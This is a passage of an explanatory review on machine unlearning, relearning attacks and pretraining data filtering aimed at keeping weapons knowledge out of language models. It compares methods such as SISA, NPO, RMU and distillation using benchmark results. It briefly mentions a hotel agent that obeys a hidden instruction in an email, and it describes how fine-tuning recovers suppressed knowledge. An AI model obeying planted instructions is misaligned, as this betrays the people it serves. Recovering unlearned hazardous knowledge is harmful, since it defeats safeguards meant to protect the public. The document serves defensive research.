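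The risk with weapons knowledge is that the model has it at all. If a document contains a dangerous recipe, training on it teaches the model to predict every step, even if the document is marked "bad". The developer of a closed model can control the marker, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can use the marker to request the bad kind of text. Rewriting harmful documents as lessons doesn't solve this either, because Maini and colleagues designed their lessons to keep the facts. Keeping the facts makes sense for the history of lynching, but a lesson based on the household manual would still teach which cleaning products give off poisonous gas. If the developer told the rewriting model to leave such details out, the method would amount to filtering.

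An advantage of training on correct responses is that an example can pair a request for instructions for making a weapon with a refusal, and leave out the instructions. A developer can therefore teach a model to decline questions about weapons while keeping the answers out of its training data.

The hidden instruction in the hotel's email is more like toxicity than knowledge of weapons, because an agent that doesn't know the trick can still fall for it. Some computer-security knowledge is harder to classify, because the details that help a model recognise malicious software may also help someone write it.

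The results for labels and lessons can't settle whether models should be trained on weapons information, because the studies measured toxic sentences, misaligned answers or compliance with harmful requests. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still contain the instructions. A better test would replace dangerous facts with invented recipes for substances that don't exist. Researchers could pretrain one model on these recipes with a "bad" label, another on lessons based on them, and a third without them. They would then question each model under the "good" marker, under the "bad" marker and after a little fine-tuning. If the labelled model could recite the recipes under the "bad" marker, the label would not protect against someone who has the weights.

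## What unlearning means and how it is done

A developer who has trained a model on a dangerous recipe, and doesn't trust that labeling it "bad" will keep the model from repeating it, can try to remove the recipe from the weights. Whether this succeeds depends partly on what the developer means by unlearning.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The strictest standard is a model trained from scratch on the same data without the deleted part. Training is partly random, because the software shuffles the documents, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare the whole range of models that training could produce. If D is the data that stays and d is the data to delete, unlearning is exact when

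distribution of models (train on D and d, then unlearn d) = distribution of models (train on D alone)

Nobody could then tell from the weights whether the model had ever trained on d. Retraining without d meets this standard by definition, but for the largest Olmo 3 model it would mean repeating about 56 days of work.

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights to try to make the model behave much like the retrained one. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that some of these methods come with a proof of how close the result is, but that nearly all of those were developed for classifiers. The usual methods for language models have no such proof, and developers rarely have a retrained model for comparison. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) therefore states a looser goal: the model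 should no longer memorise the chosen content and should preserve everything else.

### Data, knowledge and abilities

Suppose the hotel regrets training its agent on the raw log. It might want to remove the data, leaving the model as it would have been without the log. It might want to remove knowledge, such as who stayed at the hotel that night, even if the training data also included a newspaper article about one of the guests. Or it might want to remove an ability, such as writing hidden instructions that fool other agents, wherever the model learned it.

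The exact definition covers only the first of these aims, because only data has a clear boundary. To remove knowledge or an ability, developers have to choose texts to represent it. Qiu and colleagues say developers usually collect or generate these texts and treat them as the data to forget. They consider removing knowledge or abilities much harder than removing particular texts, because people, events and ideas are connected. The danger in weapons information lies mostly in knowledge and abilities, so removing it is the harder kind of problem.

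### Origins in privacy

According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Cao and Yang were the first to propose machine unlearning. In their 2015 method, the algorithm learns from a small number of sums computed from the training data, not from the data directly. For example, if a simple spam filter only counts how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail, it can forget an email by subtracting that email's words from the totals. A neural network can't do this, because each training step depends on the weights that all the earlier steps produced.

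Much of the early interest in unlearning came from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, with some exceptions. Researchers often assume that this right covers models trained on the data, though Bogen and colleagues say the question is still open. Deleting a whole model because one person out of thousands objected would be extreme, so researchers looked for a way to remove only that person's influence. They later applied the idea to copyrighted books and dangerous knowledge.

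### SISA: retraining only a part

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed for exact unlearning by reorganising training. In their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), the developer splits the data into equal shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. The models share nothing during training, so each document influences only one of them. With ten shards, deleting a document means retraining one model on a tenth of the data, which takes about a tenth of the work of retraining them all.

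Slicing reduces retraining a little further. The developer trains each model on the first slice of its shard, then on the first two slices, and so on, saving the weights before adding each slice. After a deletion, training restarts from the last copy saved before the document was added. With ten slices and the same number of passes at each stage, the developer repeats 18% of the shard's training to delete a document in the last slice and all of it to delete one in the first. The average is 70%, so a typical deletion would take about 7% of the work of retraining the whole system.

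These savings shrink as requests accumulate. Ten random deletions handled together affect 6.5 of the ten shards on average, and 30 deletions affect 9.6. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops helping when the requests reach about three times the number of shards.

The researchers tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. On a dataset of shopping records, unlearning was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining after eight requests, and on pictures of house numbers it was 2.45 times as fast after 18. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories, unlearning was only 1.36 times as fast after 39 requests, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points because each model had too few examples of each category to learn from. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the accuracy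 loss to about two points. Researchers still use SISA for image classifiers. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, uses it to remove a whole category.

SISA does not suit a single large language model. The developer has to split the data before training, so nobody can apply the method to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B, as Bogen and colleagues point out. Language models also benefit from very broad training text, and if the data were split among ten models, each would see only a tenth of it. The developer would then have to run all ten to produce each token.

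Even if a developer accepted these drawbacks, SISA would help little when the target is a fact. In the earlier example, 21 pages still described a poison after the developer had removed duplicates. If those pages were spread at random over ten shards, about nine shards would contain at least one of them, so the developer would have to retrain nearly everything to make the model forget the poison. SISA is more practical for fine-tuning, where there is less data and the developer can train a small set of added weights for each shard.

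### Gradient ascent

Most unlearning methods for language models start from the finished weights and train them a little further. They use a forget set, the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. The general aim is to minimise

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L_forget is low when the model has forgotten, L_retain is low when it still performs well on the retain set, and λ sets how much the second goal counts.

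Gradient ascent is the simplest way to forget. It takes the ordinary training step and reverses the sign:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇ log p(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is the text to forget, p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives y after x, and η is the step size. The method tries to reverse the training on y, but it doesn't take the model back through its earlier weights, because the model has since trained on many other documents.

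The larger problem is that gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point. Suppose the model gives the next word of a dangerous text a probability of 0.6. At the output, gradient ascent pushes the word down with a strength of 0.4 at first, 0.9 once its probability has fallen to 0.1, and 0.99 at a probability of 0.01. Ordinary training slows down as it succeeds, but gradient ascent pushes hardest when the model has already forgotten the word. Because the model uses the same weights for other text, its predictions there are damaged too.

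Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget some of them. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them in pretraining, so fine-tuning a second copy without the chosen authors gives a proper retrained model for comparison. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the authors, the model came closest to the retrained one after six steps and then deteriorated drastically. Such models tend to produce repeated words or gibberish. Stopping early would help, but the right moment varied between cases with no clear pattern.

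### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues adapted preference tuning by keeping only the worse response in each pair. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats each text in the forget set as a response to avoid. Its loss is the average over the forget set of

(2/β) log(1 + (p_θ / p_ref)^β)

where p_θ is the probability the model now gives the text, p_ref is the probability that an unchanged copy of the original model gives it, and β is a positive number chosen by the developer. The resulting step is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight:

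W = 2 p_θ^β / (p_θ^β + p_ref^β)

The push weakens as the text becomes less likely. W starts at 1 because the two probabilities are equal. With β = 1, it falls to 2 × 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.18, once the text is a tenth as likely as before.

| Probability of the text, compared with the original model | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.1 | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
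| Half | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1 |
| A tenth | 0.18 | 0.89 | 1 |
| A hundredth | 0.02 | 0.77 | 1 |

As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. A large β can make NPO ease off too soon, because p_θ is the probability of a whole text. A 50-token passage becomes a tenth as likely when each token loses only about 4.5% of its probability, so at β = 1 the method would ease off while the model could still predict most of the words. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

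On TOFU, they counted forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test could not distinguish the unlearned model's answers from the retrained model's (a p-value above 0.05). Passing means only that the test found no clear difference, which doesn't prove that the two models are the same. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only NPO and its variants passed. At 10%, only NPO combined with training on the retain set passed while preserving most of the model's usefulness. With carefully tuned weights, this combination could make the model forget even 90% of the authors.

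Training on the retain set also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this training preserves the form of a good answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives a fluent wrong answer, much as the retrained model does. In *Elastic Robust Unlearning of Specific Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Sui, Ren and colleagues (2025) object that methods of this type let removed information reappear.

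TOFU is also an easy case in one respect, because the model learned about the invented authors recently and from a single source, whereas its knowledge of viruses comes from many documents. The same applies to MUSE, a benchmark in which researchers fine-tune models on news articles or Harry Potter texts and then remove them. WMDP is closer to the problem of removing dangerous knowledge, because it tests what models learned in pretraining.

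### RMU: scrambling the internal activity

Li and colleagues developed a different method alongside WMDP, now known as representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It ignores the model's answers during training and works on its activations, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. The loss is

L(θ) = average over forget set of ‖M_θ(x) − c·u‖² + λ × average over retain set of ‖M_θ(x) − M_ref(x)‖²

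M_θ(x) is the activation at a chosen layer when the model reads text x, and M_ref(x) is the corresponding activation in the original model. The vector u is a random direction that the developer draws once and keeps fixed, and c sets how far along u the target lies. The double bars mean the length of the difference between two vectors.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the target c·u was (6, 8). If a sentence about a dangerous virus produced (3, 1), its loss would be 3² + 7² = 58, and training would move it towards (6, 8). If a sentence about gardening produced (2, 5) in the original model, training would penalize any change from (2, 5). Every text in the forget set has the same target, so the later layers receive little information about the text's content.

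*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant that adjusts the distance according to the size of each text's original activation. Li and colleagues report that their method significantly lowered WMDP scores and mostly preserved MMLU scores. They warn that unlearning dual-use knowledge, especially in computer security, may harm defenders as much as attackers, so they wrote WMDP mainly about offensive knowledge and tried to leave out protective knowledge such as biosafety procedures.

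A method that shifts activations without selecting among features can affect more than its target. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing all features alike, although dangerous and useful knowledge can depend on the same features. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random direction with one associated with truthfulness. The model still unlearned, but it also did better on a test of truthful answers, which shows that the choice of direction can change behaviour outside the forget set.

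### Which methods forget, and what else they damage

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on a Llama model with eight billion weights, using the biology part of WMDP, and sorted them into three families. The first pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's, as NPO does. The second disrupts activations, as RMU does. The third trains the model to refuse or to say "I don't know", so it is hard to tell apart from ordinary refusal training.

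The NPO family of methods made models forget the most but also did the most damage to their general usefulness. NPO and RMU models scored similarly on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but NPO models were much worse at following instructions and writing out solutions to arithmetic problems, which a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed. The RMU family did best on forgetting and usefulness combined, and the NPO family did worst. The refusal family seemed weak at forgetting on multiple-choice questions, because a model trained to decline can still pick the right letter. Models trained with one refusal method, based on preference tuning, followed instructions and did arithmetic about as well as the original model.

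WMDP scores can also miss strange behaviour. In one example, models treated with NPO and RMU both chose the wrong option, which counts as successful unlearning, but wrote nonsense when they had to answer in words. A model retrained without the dangerous text would presumably write a fluent answer, even if it was wrong.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter test called SUITE. The test covers 25 facts on each of four topics, such as the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, and asks about each fact directly, in reverse and indirectly. For example, the direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart, the reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, and the indirect question refers to the event only as "the disaster of January 1986". Each question has 15 versions, and a fact counts as forgotten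 only if the model doesn't reveal it in response to any of them.

They also compared two training sets. The basic one used only direct questions for the forget set and related topics for the retain set. The full one added reverse questions and a more varied retain set, including harmless questions that shared words or sentence patterns with the forget set. The table shows the results for the Challenger topic on a small Llama model. GradDiff is gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' own method, which trains the model to refuse.

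| Method | Training set | Facts recovered by direct questions | Facts recovered by any question | Accuracy on knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 92% | 100% | 51.1% |
| GradDiff | Basic | 0% | 16% | 23.8% |
| GradDiff | Full | 4% | 4% | 45.2% |
| NPO | Basic | 16% | 96% | 40.8% |
| NPO | Full | 8% | 12% | 39.8% |
| RMU | Basic | 4% | 100% | 46.9% |
| RMU | Full | 8% | 100% | 49.8% |
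| JensUn++ | Basic | 0% | 4% | 47.1% |
| JensUn++ | Full | 0% | 0% | 50.5% |

Better training data greatly improved the results of NPO and GradDiff but hardly changed those of RMU. Some of the failures that researchers blame on an algorithm may therefore come from the training examples. After RMU, the model stopped giving the facts in answer to direct questions but still gave them in answer to reverse ones, perhaps because it had learned to react to questions that name the disaster.

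Fan and colleagues rated RMU highly, but they tested it differently. They removed a broad subject and measured average scores, while Peleg and colleagues removed 25 facts and counted a single leak in 45 questions as a failure. RMU may suit a whole field better than a short list of facts. The stricter test is more relevant for dangerous knowledge, since an attacker can rephrase a question as often as necessary.

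The damage was greatest for knowledge closely related to the target. The original model answered 44% of questions about the shuttle Challenger that had nothing to do with the disaster. After training on the basic set, the model answered 16% with NPO and none with GradDiff, RMU or JensUn++. When asked which letter is the first to repeat in the word "Challenger", the original model correctly answered L, but the RMU model repeated the word "Answer". Some methods also replaced facts about real people with invented, damaging claims, which could be worse for those people than the original information.

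### When the remaining knowledge implies the missing fact

Some of these failures would persist even with a perfect algorithm. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget a politician's age at death but remember the years she was born and died. A model that can subtract can still work out her age to within a year. To prevent this, the developer must also remove one of the years, stop the model from subtracting, or train it to refuse the question, though refusal leaves the knowledge in place.

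Peleg and colleagues conclude that the retain set, the examples of what a model should keep, determines what it can forget. Their indirect questions show how a forgotten fact can be recovered through other facts. The model may no longer link "Challenger" to 73 seconds, but it still has information about what happened in January 1986. Developers can't list everything a model should keep, so they have to use examples to mark the boundary between what to keep and what to forget, and the model has to infer where that boundary lies in cases the examples don't cover.

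The household manual's warning raises the same difficulty. Anyone who understands enough chemistry can work out which cleaning products give off a poisonous gas, so a model that still knows chemistry may be able to reconstruct the warning after unlearning the page. Removing enough chemistry to prevent this would make the model worse at explaining how to clean a kitchen safely. Li and colleagues use this overlap, reasoning that a model that has lost knowledge of a weapon's components will also have lost much of what it needs to build one. This works best when the components have few other uses, but much of biology and computer security has many.

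### Why deleting data may not prevent the output

Exact unlearning guarantees that a document no longer influences the weights. Bogen and colleagues argue that people often mistake this for a guarantee about what the model can produce. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, yet it could draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the data included people's holiday photographs from places such as Disney World.

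A model can also infer facts that were not in its training data. If a patient has her records deleted, the model may still have learned from similar patients, and a user who types in her age and address might get a correct guess about her health. Users can also paste deleted information into the prompt, and the model can then reason with it. For example, a user could paste in a dangerous paper that has been removed from the weights but is still on the internet.

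These examples show that such outputs are possible, but not how common they are. The Mickey Mouse case is also partly due to incomplete deletion, because pictures of the character remained in the data. Bogen and colleagues accept that removing data may make similar outputs less likely. The reduction could be large for a technical detail that few documents contain, but nobody can assume any reduction without testing the model. The researchers add that a developer can delete a particular paper on designing viruses, but "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is a pattern spread over many documents, with no obvious set to delete.

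A model that has stopped giving an answer hasn't necessarily lost the data behind it. Bogen and colleagues class most unlearning methods for language models as suppression, along with output filters, because these methods make unwanted text less likely without guaranteeing that its source has left the weights. Suppression is sometimes enough. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. However, suppression probably won't satisfy a law that requires a company to delete someone's training data.

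The hotel therefore needs to know why it wants the log gone. If a guest never agreed to the use of her data, the hotel should retrain the agent from weights saved before it trained on the log, even if the agent's answers would not change. If the hotel is worried that the agent obeys hidden instructions, retraining without the log may not help, because the agent had already obeyed one before it trained on the log.

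## Whether unlearned knowledge is removed or only suppressed

If a model fails questions about a poison after unlearning, the knowledge may be gone from its weights (removal), or the model may still have it but have learned not to express it (suppression). Its answers can look the same either way, but further training should have different results. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the dates of 100 unrelated events, and someone then trains it on 80 of those dates. If the dates were removed, the model will learn the 80 but still have to guess the other 20. If they were only suppressed, training on the 80 may undo the suppression and bring back the other 20 as well.

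### Training on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this prediction into a test. Their definition of removal applies to facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but suppose it had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the resulting weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases:

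I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the right answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Deeb and Roger estimate the mutual information by trying to recover the answers.

The researchers split a set of independent facts into five parts of 157 questions and applied unlearning to all five. Then they trained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. The facts included dates of twentieth-century events and a selection of WMDP questions with little information in common. They used ordinary prose for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the later training and test, because a fact that has been removed should be missing in every format.

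Most of the experiments used a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. The unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set. Training the model again after unlearning recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy on facts it had learned in pretraining.

That percentage is the unlearned model's score divided by the original model's score after the same further training, so it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the original margin above chance. Even after correcting for guessing, most of the knowledge was still there.

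Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the knowledge meant to be kept fell to 25%, further training still recovered the dates. The need to preserve other knowledge therefore doesn't fully explain why the methods failed.

These 2024 results cover the methods of that time, though researchers still use the test on newer ones. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2024 finding, by Łucki and colleagues, that further training can restore unlearned knowledge even when the new data has little to do with it.

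### Telling recovery from new learning

A higher score after further training doesn't always mean that the model had hidden knowledge. The new training text may state or imply the tested facts, as when a model learns four steps of a process and works out the fifth. To rule this out, researchers need to give the same further training to a model that never learned the facts, as in the control for the hotel's log.

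Deeb and Roger made this comparison with randomly generated birthdays. After training on four of the five parts, a model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the fifth, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They couldn't do the same for facts from pretraining without pretraining another model, so they instead chose facts that don't imply one another. It's convincing that dates are independent in this way, but less convincing for facts about biology.

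Unlearning worked better on the birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, but it was still high after RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, this is another reason why good results on TOFU may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining.

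To check that their test could detect hidden knowledge, the researchers built a model that certainly had some. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and further training brought it back to 83%. A high score after further training is evidence that knowledge was hidden, but a low score is weaker evidence that it was removed, because if a model hid each fact in a different place, uncovering some might not uncover the rest.

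Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, could make a better comparison because they pretrained their own small models. One learned English and Korean, the other only English. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Then they trained both on Korean. The bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. They got the same result when they used multiplication and division instead of Korean.

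New learning can't explain the difference, because both models trained on the same Korean text. The experiment also shows that even if a method that works on a model's answers made the model behave exactly as if it had never seen the dangerous text, the knowledge might still be easy to bring back.

### Why the knowledge comes back

Text about a forgotten subject seems to have less of an advantage over other text in restoring it than an earlier benchmark suggested. Yoon and colleagues noticed that the benchmark's sets of on-topic text were larger, so models trained on them for more steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps and compared the best result from each, most of the advantage disappeared.

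Some researchers argue that whether further training brings back forgotten knowledge depends more on the form of the training sentences than on their subject. In one experiment, they made a model forget the full names of invented authors from the TOFU dataset, then trained it either on other facts about the same authors or on the full names of different authors. In one comparison, the other facts never brought the forgotten names back, while the names of different authors did so after a few training steps.

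Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the wording that the answers share. Suppose the model has a 0.9 probability of starting its answer with "The full name of the author is" and then a 0.5 probability of giving the right name. If unlearning cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the full answer appears only 0.05% of the time. Training on other authors can restore the opening words, and the full answer then appears 45% of the time. In the experiments, unlearning did suppress the shared wording more than the names.

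The effect also occurred with knowledge from pretraining. A model that had unlearned facts about Harry Potter recovered many of them after being trained on similar questions about other fictional worlds, such as one about Frodo Baggins's birthday. Training on a text about Harry Potter that contained the answers to half of the test questions had little effect. However, the test had only ten questions, and another model graded the answers.

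Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the cause inside the model. They estimated each unit's contribution to an answer by multiplying its activity by the effect of a small change in that activity on the answer's probability. Units with a positive result support the answer, and those with a negative result oppose it. For example, suppose support totals 5 and opposition totals 1. Unlearning could balance them by reducing support to 1 or by raising opposition to 5. In the second case, the support remains, and any later training that disturbs the opposing units can bring the answer back. Yang and colleagues found that common unlearning methods increased opposition more than they reduced support.

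Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the directions in which a model's activations vary most from one piece of text to another. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along those directions, and later training often reversed more than 90% of the change. It reversed much less of the change along the minor directions. In their simplified theory, the share that returns along a given direction is about

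1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. By the time 95% of the change has reversed along one direction, only about 3% has reversed along another with a hundredth of the variance.

All three explanations could describe the same process, but this is only a guess because the teams measured different things on different data. Wording that many texts share would probably show up in the dominant directions, and the opposing units might act along those directions too.

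### How well the proposed remedies work

Yoon and colleagues had another model rephrase the questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent with the rephrased questions, training on other authors' names no longer brought the forgotten ones back. The model also kept more of the knowledge it was meant to keep, and its answers about the remaining authors scored 0.41 for overlap with the correct ones, compared with 0.10 without rephrasing. The main tests used TOFU, so the result may overstate how well the method works on knowledge from pretraining. But it agrees with Peleg and colleagues' finding that more varied training examples can greatly improve unlearning.

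SSIUU, a method from Yang and colleagues, adds a penalty to gradient ascent that discourages growth in opposition. They tested it on facts about celebrities that a small Llama model had learned in pretraining. After unlearning with SSIUU, training on a tenth of the forget set brought back 14.8% of the other forgotten facts, compared with 48.1% after gradient ascent without the penalty and 18.3% after ordinary NPO. On a Qwen model, the difference between SSIUU and NPO was larger, at 4.8% and 23.3%.

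*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FDCU, a method that strongly limits changes to any weight that doesn't already support the dangerous answer. This is meant to prevent the model from using idle weights to suppress the answer. The method also protects weights that matter for general knowledge. Xiao and colleagues instead changed the unlearning loss so that it acts on the minor directions.

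Both teams compared their methods with CIR, a 2025 method that tries not to change the activity patterns that harmful and harmless text share. The table shows how accurately Llama models with eight billion weights answered the computer-security part of WMDP. The original model in Xiao and colleagues' test scored 57.6%.

| Further training | Unlearning method | After unlearning | After further training |
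|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues: 80% of the facts | RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| | CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| | CIR, acting on minor directions | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Li and colleagues: 20% of the forget set | Gradient ascent | 35.4% | 59.6% |
| | SSIUU | 33.2% | 35.6% |
| | CIR | 27.9% | 27.1% |
| | FDCU | 27.3% | 27.4% |

With CIR, accuracy rose by 17 points in one test and fell slightly in the other. The models and data weren't identical, but the amount of further training probably explains much of the difference. Calling a method robust therefore means little without describing the attack it resisted.

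FDCU's advantage over CIR was small. Across three models and two subjects, it scored less than one point better in five comparisons and slightly worse in the sixth. It also used CIR's loss in these experiments, so much of its performance may come from CIR. A separate test on harmful requests provides better evidence for blocking suppressors. After further training, a small Qwen model refused 88.6% of the requests with the block and 81.2% without it, although the two versions had been almost equal beforehand.

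Targeting the minor directions had a larger effect. When Xiao and colleagues combined it with CIR, accuracy after further training was 3.3 to 8.5 points lower in all six comparisons. Without CIR, the reduction was usually under four points. Avoiding the same number of randomly chosen directions left accuracy at 37.6% in the computer-security test, so the choice of directions matters.

However, their headline measure, the increase in accuracy during further training, exaggerates the benefit. The increase fell from 17.0 points to 5.7 in the table, but about half of that reduction comes from a higher score before the further training, 25.9% instead of 20.2%.

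### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Lee and colleagues try to leave the hidden knowledge behind in the old weights by using distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the predictions of a teacher model. Developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

The simplest version of the method applies ordinary unlearning to the teacher, then trains a student with random starting weights to match the teacher's predictions. If the teacher has stopped predicting Korean, the student has little chance to learn it. The students learned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned teachers regained it, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen any Korean.

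How resistant the student is depends on its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, one unlearning method left a teacher that could still solve 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems. Its student was less resistant than the student of a teacher that scored 1.3% and 80%.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO. The student's starting weights are

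θ(start) = (1 − α) θ(unlearned) + α β N

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α controls how much of the old model to discard. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its old value and gains a little noise. Higher values of α made the student more resistant to relearning but also lengthened the repair.

At its strongest setting, UNDO made the small models about as resistant as models retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much compute. If that ratio held for the largest Olmo 3 model, whose base model took about 47 days to produce, UNDO would take 28 to 38 days. The real saving is probably smaller, because Lee and colleagues counted training steps, and each distillation step also runs the teacher. But they needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. If a developer was going to distil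 the model anyway, applying unlearning first would add little compute.

The gains were less impressive on WMDP. Lee and colleagues distilled a Gemma model with two billion weights on text amounting to only 0.015% of its original pretraining data. Relearning became harder, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between forgetting and general ability. Lee and colleagues think more distillation would help, which is plausible. But the best results so far come from very small models and from abilities that are easy to separate, such as Korean and English. A dangerous virology paper is harder to separate from harmless ones because it shares most of its vocabulary with them.

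### What happens when other researchers test a method

Some defences have looked weaker in other researchers' tests. RepNoise, for example, adds noise to a model's harmful representations to make it resist fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger trained a RepNoise model with a wide range of settings and eventually matched the accuracy they got by fine-tuning the original model. Lee and colleagues found that longer retraining weakened both RepNoise and a method that seeks weights for which small changes have little effect. Xiao and colleagues reported inconsistent gains from the second method.

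SSIUU held up better in the FDCU team's tests. Further training raised its WMDP scores by 0.8 to 3.3 points, compared with 5 to 24 points for gradient ascent. This is useful support, since a competing team has no reason to favor the method. But the same team chose the attack, and people promoting a new method have little incentive to look for an attack that would defeat it. Tests would be more informative if outsiders chose the data and the amount of further training, and if a never-trained model were included wherever possible.

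### When suppression is enough

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety does not strictly require removal, because making the information hard to reach may be enough. This is most plausible for a closed model, whose developer could even leave the weights unchanged and intervene as the model runs. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning methods, says this approach preserves general ability but may leave the underlying knowledge in place.

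Suppression can fail in a closed model too. Deeb and Roger cite a study in which people bypassed RMU with handwritten prompts, even though it had resisted many automated attacks. Fine-tuning services can also bring back unlearned knowledge. When Yang and colleagues trained unlearned Llama models on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, between 13% and 33% of the forgotten facts came back, depending on the unlearning method. A provider that checks customers' data only for dangerous subjects would miss this, so it should also retest the model after fine-tuning.

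The distinction between recovering knowledge and learning it anew matters for the safety of open-weight models, because the risk depends on how much a user must already have to restore the knowledge. If restoring it takes a complete collection of dangerous papers, the model adds little to what the user could learn by reading them. But if a few of the papers bring back the contents of the others, or if harmless text is enough, the model is a source of dangerous information.

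*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods up to mid-2026 and distinguishes three levels of success: suppressing behaviour, weakening the internal representation, and true forgetting. It treats suppression as sufficient for copyrighted text but requires true forgetting for hazardous knowledge, and none of the methods it reviews achieved that. This requirement amounts to exact unlearning, which may be stricter than necessary. A developer could reasonably accept a method if restoring the knowledge took about as much data and computation as teaching it to a model that had never had it.

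Even this lower standard is difficult to check. Deeb and Roger's test works for separate facts, but an ability such as programming doesn't divide into independent pieces, so there is no clean way to train on some and test on the rest. Lee and colleagues tested for abilities by comparing how quickly models learned them, which requires a model that was never trained on the ability. For a large model, a developer would have to pretrain a second one without the dangerous material, and could then release that one instead.

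## Filtering harmful text before training language models

To pretrain a model without dangerous material, so that it has nothing to unlearn, a developer has to find that material among hundreds of millions of documents. Filtering software classifies far more documents than people can check, and many dangerous documents look much like useful ones.

### From word list to trained model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a filter meant to produce language models that know little about biological weapons but are otherwise normal. The paper uses the biology part of WMDP to represent the knowledge the filter should keep out.

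The first stage of filtering used a word list. A language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents in WMDP's forget set for biology, and software searched all the training data for these terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of them and went into the training set without further checks. A word search takes little computation, but it can't distinguish harmful instructions from safety advice. For example, a hospital's advice on flu might contain several of the terms.

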